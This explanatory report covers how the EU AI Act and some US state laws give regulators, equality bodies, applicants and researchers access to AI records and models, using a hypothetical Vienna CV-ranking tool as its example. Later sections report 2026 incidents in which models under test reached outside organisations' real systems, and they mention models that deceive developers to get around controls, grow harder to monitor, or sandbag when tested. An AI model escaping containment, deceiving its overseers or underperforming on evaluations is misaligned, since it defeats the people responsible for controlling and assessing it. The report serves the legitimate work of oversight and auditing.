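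None of this helps with most Annex III systems. Söderlund expects confidential outside scrutiny before sale to be marginal for them, and questions whether systems that decide on social benefits are less risky than medical software, which needs an outside assessor. Söderlund adds that even a careful assessor tests a system on particular data and can't guarantee how it will behave on other data.

### Market surveillance authorities

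The authority in charge depends on how an organisation uses the system. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, financial supervisors normally cover AI that banks use to provide financial services, and the existing product authorities cover AI in devices and lifts. For AI used in policing, migration and courts, member states must choose data protection authorities or bodies that meet the same conditions.

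The authority responsible for the CV tool may demand full access to the company's documentation and to the data sets used in development, as far as its task requires. The EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019 also lets it, for example, inspect without notice and buy samples under a cover identity. Article 74 allows it to do both remotely. For software, a sample presumably means an account. Officials could pose as a small employer, rerun the paired-CV test and compare the scores with the company's signed report. This may be the most useful power, because officials would be testing the version that customers get, at a time the company did not choose.

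Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must show that it needs the code to assess compliance, and that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. It makes sense to try those first, because someone reading the CV tool's code would find the scoring formula but learn little about how many women lose points.

Article 74 does not mention the trained model's parameters, although a notified body can get access to them. An authority that wanted them from a provider would have to argue that they count as documentation or code, or rely on its general power to demand technical data. This gap matters most when a provider trained its own ranking model and did the conformity assessment itself, because no notified body would have seen the parameters either.

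In the Vienna case, the parameters belong to the language model's maker. The national authority could prove from outside that scores fell after the update, but the AI Office has the powers to question that company about its model, under Articles 91 and 92.

Söderlund considers market surveillance authorities the most powerful readers of system records under the Act, but points out that their scrutiny depends on their decision to intervene. An authority has no obligation to examine the documentation of a hiring tool that nobody has complained about.

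### The AI Office

The EU's amended Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If the language model's maker launched its own CV-ranking product, the Office would supervise it. The Office also has exclusive competence over AI systems that are, or are part of, a platform or search engine that the Commission has designated as very large under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

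National authorities still supervise several kinds of AI system even where the provider also made the model. These are systems related to Annex I products or critical infrastructure, systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions, and systems for the administration of justice. National authorities also supervise most deployers. In an inquiry into one hiring process, the AI Office could therefore examine the provider's file while a national authority examines the employer's logs.

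According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the aim is coherence, because the Commission already supervises the models and has enforcement powers over the largest platforms. The recitals make a platform's own risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the first place to look, but authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

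Articles 75a to 75d give the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority and set out how it must use them. It can begin with a simple request, which a provider may refuse to answer but may not answer misleadingly. It can then issue a binding decision, with penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Its inspectors may enter business premises, copy records, question staff, record the answers and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

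The Office also has two powers that go beyond those Article 74 lists for national authorities. It may order a company to give access to its system and explain it, and it may order the company to preserve data and documents. A preservation order would be valuable in a case like the Vienna one, where the law allows the company to delete logs after six months, but the national authority supervising that company has no equally explicit power under the Act to issue one.

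The Office may also appoint outside experts and auditors, so an academic could examine a high-risk system from the inside, but only under conditions the Office sets. If a system needs a third-party conformity assessment, the Office is responsible for it and delegates the work to a notified body. The provider apparently can't choose the notified body, as it usually can.

A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office must state within four months whether it will act. If a company offers commitments, the Office can make them binding and end the case. If the Office finds a breach, it can order corrections and impose fines.

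Article 75d requires the Office to publish its decisions, with the names of the parties and the main content, so the public learns about these cases. Read literally, this includes decisions to close a case for lack of grounds. Söderlund explains why that could matter with an example from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. In the early 2010s, the US Federal Trade Commission investigated whether Google favoured its own services in search results, then dropped the matter with only a short statement. Outsiders could not tell whether the evidence was weak or the agency had yielded to pressure.

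### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

The rejected applicant would more naturally turn to an equality body than to a product-safety authority. Article 77 gives equality bodies, data protection authorities and others that enforce fundamental-rights law a right to records created under the Act. The 2026 amendment changed how they get these records.

The 2024 text of the AI Act's *Article 77* let a designated body request any documentation on an Annex III system that it needed for its work, and required it to inform the market surveillance authority of the request. Under the amended text, the body has to ask that authority for access. The authority must grant it without undue delay, if necessary by first getting the records from the provider or deployer. But the new right covers information as well as documentation, requires a machine-readable format, and is no longer limited to Annex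 III systems.

The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) is one of nine such bodies in Ireland. In its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter to the Irish government, IHREC welcomed the wider scope but objected that the proposal would turn the market surveillance authority into a "gatekeeper". It feared delays, selective disclosure and a heavy burden on the authorities. In *The AI Omnibus* (EDRi, 2026), the digital-rights network European Digital Rights and eight other organisations also list the change among the ways the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards.

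Companies no longer have to deal with several public bodies asking for the same file under this article. In a joint opinion, the EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), supported a central contact point as more efficient. But they wanted the market surveillance authority to act only as an administrative contact point that passes on requests and documents, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' summary, *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

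Legislators did not write that limit into the article. The body may see only what it needs for its mandate, and the article does not specify who decides what it needs. A market surveillance authority could therefore refuse a request, at least until a court overruled it. The preamble preserves any power a body has under other laws to question companies directly, so a data protection authority, which has strong powers of its own, loses little from a refusal. An equality body without such powers depends on the market surveillance authority, even when it wants to know why that authority has not acted.

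If the documents don't show whether fundamental-rights law has been breached, the body can also make a reasoned request under Article 77(3) for the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of a high-risk system. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. IHREC argued that a file should count as insufficient if it lacks error rates by protected characteristic, or if people who are not AI experts can't understand it. On that reading, a vague file would give an equality body grounds to request a test, and providers would have good reason to write clearer files.

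### Employers and applicants

The employer, as deployer, gets the instructions for use but has no right to the technical documentation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines these instructions as information on matters such as the system's intended purpose and proper use. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the system's accuracy, its known risks, and how to interpret and oversee its output. Unlike most outsiders, an employer can also run the tool on CVs of its own choosing.

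Applicants have a right to know that an employer is using a high-risk system to make or support a decision about them. Article 86 adds a right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the decision relies on an Annex III system (other than critical infrastructure) and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

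The explanation comes from the employer, who may know only that the tool gave the applicant 61 points. Article 86 doesn't entitle her to the file, to other applicants' scores, or to an explanation from the provider.

She can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, as can anyone else with grounds to suspect a breach, including a trade union or a researcher who was never an applicant. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article doesn't give the complainant a right to an investigation or a copy of the results.

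European data protection law may already entitle people affected by automated decisions to more information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The scoring company claimed its method was a trade secret. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

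If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. In the essay *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the Maltese lawyer Gauci (2025) interprets this to mean that a company can no longer decide for itself what is secret.

The ruling concerns automated decisions, and the Court had already held in 2023 that producing a score can count as one if another company draws strongly on it. A hiring score might qualify if recruiters nearly always follow the ranking. The rejected applicant could then learn that she would have scored 74 instead of 61 without the three-year gap. That would be useful evidence for her own case, but to show that the update had harmed women in general, someone would have to collect many such explanations or see the company's data.

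### The public database

Anyone will be able to look up most Annex III systems in the EU database. Providers register information about each system, and public authorities that use it must add a summary of any assessment they had to make of its effects on fundamental rights. If a notified body was involved, the system's entry includes a copy of its certificate.

The public learns least from the database about systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, where the state has most power over people. Providers register these systems in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open, and even there the entry omits the system's operating logic and certificate. IHREC complained that bodies protecting fundamental rights can't see this section either, and suggested that market surveillance authorities give them summaries. Critical-infrastructure systems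 go into national registers, and details of real-world tests are public only if the provider agrees.

The Commission originally proposed to abolish registration for systems that a provider considers not high-risk. EDRi objected that even the authorities would then not know which providers had exempted themselves, so they could hardly ask them why. Parliament and the member states kept registration but shortened the entry. EDRi seems right that dropping the countries of sale from the entry makes it harder to track a product across borders. For example, a Spanish group that found a faulty CV-copying program could look it up but would not learn whether Portuguese employers could buy it too.

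### Researchers

The Act gives researchers no right to see a file, a data set or a model. Like anyone else, they can read the database, submit complaints, and test systems they can buy or use. The Digital Services Act is an example of how a right of access could work.

Article 40 of that law requires very large platforms and search engines to give data to researchers whom a national regulator has vetted. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their project must study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to fundamental rights, or the platform's measures against those risks. This route to non-public data opened on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect.

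Most experience so far comes from a second route in the same article, which covers data that is publicly accessible on a platform and requires no vetting by a regulator. Platforms have often made this route difficult to use. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome, and that December it fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing researchers. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) also refer to their work on X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta, where they found that restrictions on automated data access prevented outsiders from verifying what the companies report.

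A legal right to data can take years to produce any, but even a contested right gives researchers something to enforce. Researchers could apply for internal data to study how LinkedIn, a designated platform, shows job advertisements to men and women, but not to study how the Vienna company's tool ranks them, although that tool might have more influence on who gets a job.

### Confidentiality and publication

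Authorities disclose little to outsiders because Article 78 of the AI Act requires them, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the law to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary", and must delete it once they no longer need it. If police or migration authorities developed a high-risk system themselves, its file stays on their premises, and only officials with security clearance may read it. Authorities may still issue warnings about a dangerous system.

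The European Commission's *Recital 167* reproduces the legislators' reasoning that confidentiality supports trustful cooperation between authorities. There are other good arguments for confidentiality. If a scoring method were published, competitors could copy it and applicants could write their CVs to suit it. Published training data could reveal other people's job histories. Companies would also have one more reason to keep their lists of foreseeable risks short if those lists were published.

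Gauci believes that Article 78 protects companies even from the regulators. On this view, a company can claim secrecy with little evidence, while the authority must first establish its right to see the material. Söderlund reads the Act almost the opposite way, arguing that providers must hand over what the law requires even if it is a trade secret, and that the duty of confidentiality makes this acceptable.

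The text supports Söderlund. "Strictly necessary" restricts what an authority may ask for, and the article gives the company no right to refuse a request because the answer is secret. Gauci has a better point about procedure, since the Act sets no deadline for resolving confidentiality disputes and a company could gain months by starting one. Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a confidentiality claim, after which the authority would automatically see the material in a secure setting.

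Confidential access may be enough to make companies behave better. In Burnat and Davidson's mathematical model, an AI vendor decides how much to spend on preventing harm, and a regulator can punish it only on the basis of evidence. The vendor makes its system only as auditable as buyers require, and buyers have little reason to look for problems if switching vendors is expensive. In the worked example, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 37% when switching is expensive and there are no independent audits, to 27% when switching is easier, and to zero when strong audit rights are added.

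With the example's values, the audit rights alone would bring the probability to zero, however expensive switching was, partly because the example assumes that independent auditors are certain to find the evidence. The numbers are therefore not a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible, and it works without publication as long as the evidence reaches someone who can impose a penalty.

The model takes the regulator's enforcement as given, but the case for publication is strongest when enforcement is in doubt. An authority that never uses its Article 74 powers adds nothing to a company's risk of being caught, and outsiders can't tell it from one that inspects diligently and finds no faults. The AI Act requires authorities to report to the Commission each year on prohibited practices and the measures they took, but it doesn't require the report to be published. Söderlund also notes that companies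 have used secrecy to hide unrepresentative data and programming errors, which other experts might have spotted.

Accuracy figures for men and women would reveal very little about how a tool works, so providers could publish them, though publishing every file would be excessive. The law already comes close to requiring providers to publish such figures for many systems. The instructions for use must describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate", and providers of most Annex III systems must upload those instructions to the public database. If the Vienna company decides that such figures are not appropriate for a hiring tool, it can leave them out without claiming a trade secret, and the public will not see them.

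## What regulators may see of general-purpose models

In the Vienna example, the fault began in a language model that another company runs. That company does not carry out a conformity assessment or deal with a notified body, because the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The model's developer must write one set of records for the authorities, another for companies that build on the model, and a summary for the public. These duties are already in force.

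### Records for three kinds of reader

Article 53 sets out what every provider of a general-purpose model has to prepare:

| Record | Reader | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Architecture, number of parameters, training method, origin and selection of data, computing power and energy used, test results |
| Information for companies that build on the model (Annex XII) | Those companies | Capabilities and limits, technical requirements, type and origin of training data |
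| Summary of training content | Anyone | Main sources of data, in a format set by the European Commission |

Providers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two records unless the model poses a systemic risk. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

If the AI Office asked for the documentation of the model inside the CV tool, it might learn that the developer had retrained the model on a new set of workplace conversations, but probably not that applicants with career gaps had begun to score lower. Ranking CVs is one of the model's thousands of uses, which also include writing poems and computer code, and Annex XI doesn't specify which of them the developer should test.

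The public summary helps even less with a problem like this. In its July 2025 template, the Commission asks developers to name large public datasets and the websites from which they collected the most text, usually the top 10% of domains. They can describe licensed data, users' data and synthetic data more generally. The summary is meant mainly to help copyright holders enforce their rights; a newspaper, for example, could find out whether its site was a major source. Many developers have published only sketchy summaries or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

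### Models with systemic risk

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, have extra duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread at scale. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk.

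Under Article 55, the provider of such a model has to do four more things:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack

So a duty to report serious incidents already applies to these models, unlike hiring tools.

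### The Code of Practice

The Act does not explain in detail how to do any of this, so independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the code can rely on it to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55, while one that does not must show the AI Office in some other way that it complies.

The code's transparency chapter contains a standard form for the documentation. Signatories keep old versions of the form for ten years and answer requests from companies that build on the model within 14 days. An investigator in the Vienna case could use the old forms to work out when the model changed, but not to rerun the CVs.

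The safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, gives a regulator the most additional information. By the time a signatory releases a model, it normally has to send the AI Office a model report that describes the model's capabilities and behaviour, the risks the company examined, and its reasons for considering them acceptable. The company must also state when those reasons would no longer hold, which the AI Office can check later. For example, a company that wrote "safe as long as the model cannot do X" has to reconsider when the model can do X.

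The report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five is a small number, but if the sample really is random, it is harder for the company to skew in its favour than examples it picks itself.

Signatories must also let independent outside evaluators test the model before release and attach the resulting reports. A signatory can skip this step if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and could not find one. The signatory chooses the evaluator, much as a manufacturer chooses its notified body.

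For serious incidents, the code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for a first report. A company has two days if its model may have caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of the model's weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

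The public sees little of this. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the first list. The Commission has warned that it may send more requests for information to companies that have not signed, since it knows less about how they comply.

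### From a request to a recall

Before August 2026, the AI Office depended largely on companies' goodwill. Anthropic, for example, offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that answering requests for information and, where necessary, giving access to models would "become mandatory" once the Office's full powers took effect.

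Under Article 91, the Commission can request the records that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, and set a deadline. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request. According to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request before imposing a fine. A company also risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

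A company's answer to a request is still its own account, so Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model directly, after consulting the member states' representatives on the AI Board. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the Office can do this to check compliance when the company's information has proved insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. In the second case, the Office doesn't have to ask the company for documents first.

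The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts, most of them academics, to two-year terms. Their tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks and advising on how to evaluate models, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it require a company to comply with the documentation rules, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Fines can reach 3% of the company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

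In urgent cases, the European Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out procedures for these powers, allows this if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law.

The Vienna company and its national authority have no such powers, but they can ask the Commission to use its own. The authority can do so when it needs help with an investigation, and a company that builds on a model can do so by complaining that the developer has broken the rules.

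### How far an evaluation can go

Article 92 mentions access through an API (an interface through which other software queries the model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company could have read that narrowly, as a few accounts and a folder of code. The European Commission's regulation makes this much harder. Access may include:

- the model's weights
- its source code
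- the infrastructure that hosts it
- internal access, up to and beyond the levels that the company gives its own employees
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model

On paper, the Commission can demand far more access than a national authority can clearly demand from the provider of a hiring tool. The access must still suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not demand the weights just to check whether a chatbot answers in Dutch.

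Under the regulation, the Commission can also set minimum speeds for the connection, and the company must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. Otherwise, a company could grant full access over a connection so slow that a thousand test questions took a month.

The Commission may also require a company to switch off any logging that could record what the Commission does with the model, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This power is useful because a developer that could read the evaluators' questions might train its next version to answer them well, and the Commission would then be measuring how well the developer had prepared the model for the test. But if the company later disputes the findings, it has no record of its own to compare with the Commission's.

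Most people who know how to test advanced models work or have worked for the developers, or sell them evaluations. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must therefore consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they had a contract with this or any other provider in at least the twelve months before the evaluation. It must also consider any earlier evaluations they did for the Commission. The experts sign a declaration of interest and must stay independent throughout the appointment. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if that expert's independence is in serious doubt.

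The regulation requires the Commission to take these ties into account, but it does not bar experts who had a contract in the past year. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, a member of the scientific panel, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Including experts with that kind of experience could mean that developers are assessed by people who hope to work for them again, but excluding them all would leave the Commission with few people who had ever tested such a model with a developer's cooperation.

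Whoever carries out an evaluation must keep it confidential. The regulation even restricts the access of the company under investigation to the Commission's file, and it gives researchers and the public no right to see the results of an evaluation.

### The first requests

The AI Office titled each of its first formal requests, dated 24 August 2026, "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the title somewhat misleading. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on models.

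Virkkunen described the requests to Euractiv two days later. Some developers of the "most advanced" models had to explain how they protect their models, physically and online, from theft by people or by an AI. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It did not send these questions to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some.

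The Office sent questions about copyright to a larger group of more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions on the subject. Outsiders can easily notice a missing summary, which may be why the Office could send so many of these requests so early, but it cannot tell from the internet whether a company's weights are safe from theft.

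Virkkunen would not name the companies in August, but in an October interview she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that models under test had gained access to outside organisations' real systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over these events. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays from the Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

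Virkkunen's speeches that month were less specific. On 9 October she told a special meeting of the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One of the topics was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. In Dublin on 14 October she listed the subjects as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", again without naming companies.

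The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, confirmed the requests to the two companies. Panel members had contributed questions to the requests since the October meeting. The Commission asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

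The request for "every instance" matters because the Commission has reason to doubt that it has heard of them all. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI notified the EU of one of the summer's incidents, but the Commission has acknowledged that the company failed to submit a required report about another, in May. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in the article that information requests "on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act".

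Three civil-society groups make a similar point in an open letter to EU leaders, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They note that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to proceed to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

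That seems right to me as a criticism of where things stand, though it is early to call it a failure.

The Commission has announced no evaluation under Article 92 so far, and everything the public knows about the companies' answers comes from speeches, interviews and press reports.

### Whether the Act reaches a model under test

The summer's incidents involved models that companies were still testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Under Article 2(8), the Act also does not apply to research, testing or development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions.

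Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis from China, combines this definition with two others: a provider is someone who places a model on the market, and placing on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this reading, the duties to document, evaluate and report begin only with release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around such concepts, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before release.

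The Commission says the duties of providers of advanced models apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Parts of the Act support this view, because they suggest that the law covers at least some of what happens before release. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold, and it may learn this before training ends.

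Critics can reply that a developer need only do these things by the time it releases the model. Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's network during a test in March, and the developer releases it in June. The developer must send the AI Office an incident report in March on the Commission's reading. If the critics are right, the Office may not learn of the break-in until it gets the model report in June, and may never learn of it if the developer abandons the model in April.

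The exception for testing in real-world conditions probably doesn't settle this, because the Act uses that term for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for the model to reach the hospital.

The Commission has the better argument about models that a company later releases, because much of Article 55 would otherwise apply too late to be useful. For models that never reach the market, the wording favours the critics. This leaves a gap in oversight, but a smaller one for companies that already sell advanced models in the EU, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office can ask how they secure their test environments because the same practices affect the models they sell, and both companies have made commitments about incidents under the code. Demanding access to an unreleased model would be much harder to defend in court, and a model that isn't on the market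 can't be recalled.

Even if the Commission won clearly, a company could say it had shut down the model in question and moved on to another, as Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares. Pandit suggests that regulators spell out which safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the company fixes the problem.

### State laws in the United States

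Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced models, and these laws cover slightly more of the development process. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Huxiu notes that this total includes later retraining. Most of the disclosure duties still begin when the company deploys the model.

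California requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A works council in Vienna may therefore learn more about an American model's safety testing from what California requires developers to publish than from the file the EU requires, which only authorities can read. However, the California reports need not mention discrimination in hiring, because the law is about mass casualties and very large financial losses.

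These large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries address part of what is disputed in Europe, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

Developers report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an incident in which a model broke into a company's servers but hurt nobody would not qualify on that ground. It might still qualify if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public can't read the incident reports, but from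 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary.

Amendments in 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act closely into line with California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main difference on incidents is a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, so New York will have specialised staff to read the records.

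Neither state requires an outside audit. California asks companies to describe any outside evaluation they use, so a company can comply by writing that it used none. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by contrast, relies on annual third-party audits and assessments of internal use, and lists development among the activities it regulates, according to Huxiu. The outside evaluations in the EU's code are the closest equivalent, but they test a particular model before release. An annual audit can also check whether the company followed its published framework. In California, a failure to do so would probably come to light only through a whistleblower or an investigation by the attorney general.

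## Theory and experiments on what each kind of access reveals

The AI Office can demand a model's weights, a national authority can test the Vienna company's tool under a cover identity, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of her score. How much each of them could learn can partly be calculated, and researchers have also begun to study it with experiments, most of them from 2026.

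### Three kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (its parameters) and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers material about the system, such as documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. Some access falls between black-box and white-box, for example when a company reveals the probability the model assigned to each possible next word.

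For the CV tool, the differences would look roughly like this:

| Access | What an auditor could do | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap, and compare the scores | Why the scores differ; the scores of CVs that nobody thought of trying |
| White-box | Trace how the language model processes a gap; search systematically for CVs with absurd scores | Where the training data came from; how recruiters use the ranking |
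| Outside-the-box | Read the test reports and the instructions sent to the language model; look up when the model changed | Whether the running tool behaves as the documents describe |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are too weak for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their conclusions depend on those guesses. Auditors also can't examine the parts of a system separately, so a filter that catches bad outputs may hide a faulty model. A developer that knows the test questions can also prepare the model for them. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small change to an input would alter the output most, and so search for failures directly.

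Google, by contrast, claimed in 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Google may have been right about source code, which usually reveals less than the weights do, but that doesn't justify withholding the weights, the data or the test results from auditors. A company can also let auditors run any analysis of the weights on its own servers, without giving them a copy.

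### Evidence about the system itself

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because the evidence it produces definitely concerns the system itself. If the Vienna company's training data contained few women, an auditor might suspect bias, but a model trained on that data might still score women fairly. With black-box access, the auditor can observe directly whether the tool gives a woman's CV a lower score than an otherwise identical man's.

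They also give practical reasons for testing. It does not expose a company's code or data. Auditors can run the same test on products that work in completely different ways, repeat it cheaply after every update, and try cases that have not yet come up. But testing can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and a court may need to know both.

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test to decide how much more access it needs. The auditor begins with a presumption, for instance that a career gap makes no difference to the score, and rejects it only if the results would be very unlikely were it true. Suppose the CV with the gap scores lower in 16 of 20 pairs. If gaps made no difference and ties never happened, the CV with the gap would score lower in at least 16 pairs about 0.6% of the time. Lawmakers can choose how unlikely the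 results must be, which determines how often an auditor accuses a blameless provider. They can also reverse the presumption, so that the provider has to show that its tool is fair.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is often not enough, though they think an auditor rarely needs to see everything. How much access an auditor needs depends largely on the fault. Twenty pairs of CVs may be enough to expose a penalty that the tool applies to nearly every career gap, if someone thinks to test career gaps. The same test would probably miss a fault that appears in one CV out of thousands.

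### How much testing can rule out

Suppose the CV tool occasionally mixes up two applicants and gives one of them the other's score. A tester submits *n* CVs and sees no mix-up. If the tool fails with probability *p* each time, independently of the other times, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this outcome is the one for which

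(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. So the 95% upper confidence limit on *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can say that the tool probably fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

That may not be reassuring. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, then 3,000 tests have a 74% chance of finding no wrong scores (0.9999 to the power of 3,000). But if employers run ten million CVs through the tool, about 1,000 applicants get the wrong score. The tester would need about 30,000 clean results to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000.

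The limit is also much weaker for small groups. If 2% of the test CVs list a foreign degree, only 60 of the 3,000 tests concern such applicants, and 60 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5% in that group.

All this assumes that the tests resemble real use. Tests on 3,000 CVs for office jobs can't support a claim about how a system handles nurses' CVs. Documentation and internal access help partly because a tester who knows where a system is weak can find failures much faster by concentrating on those cases. But if those tests find no failures, the 3/*n* limit doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the tests are not a random sample of it. An AI system may also behave differently when someone is testing it, a possibility that *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) investigates.

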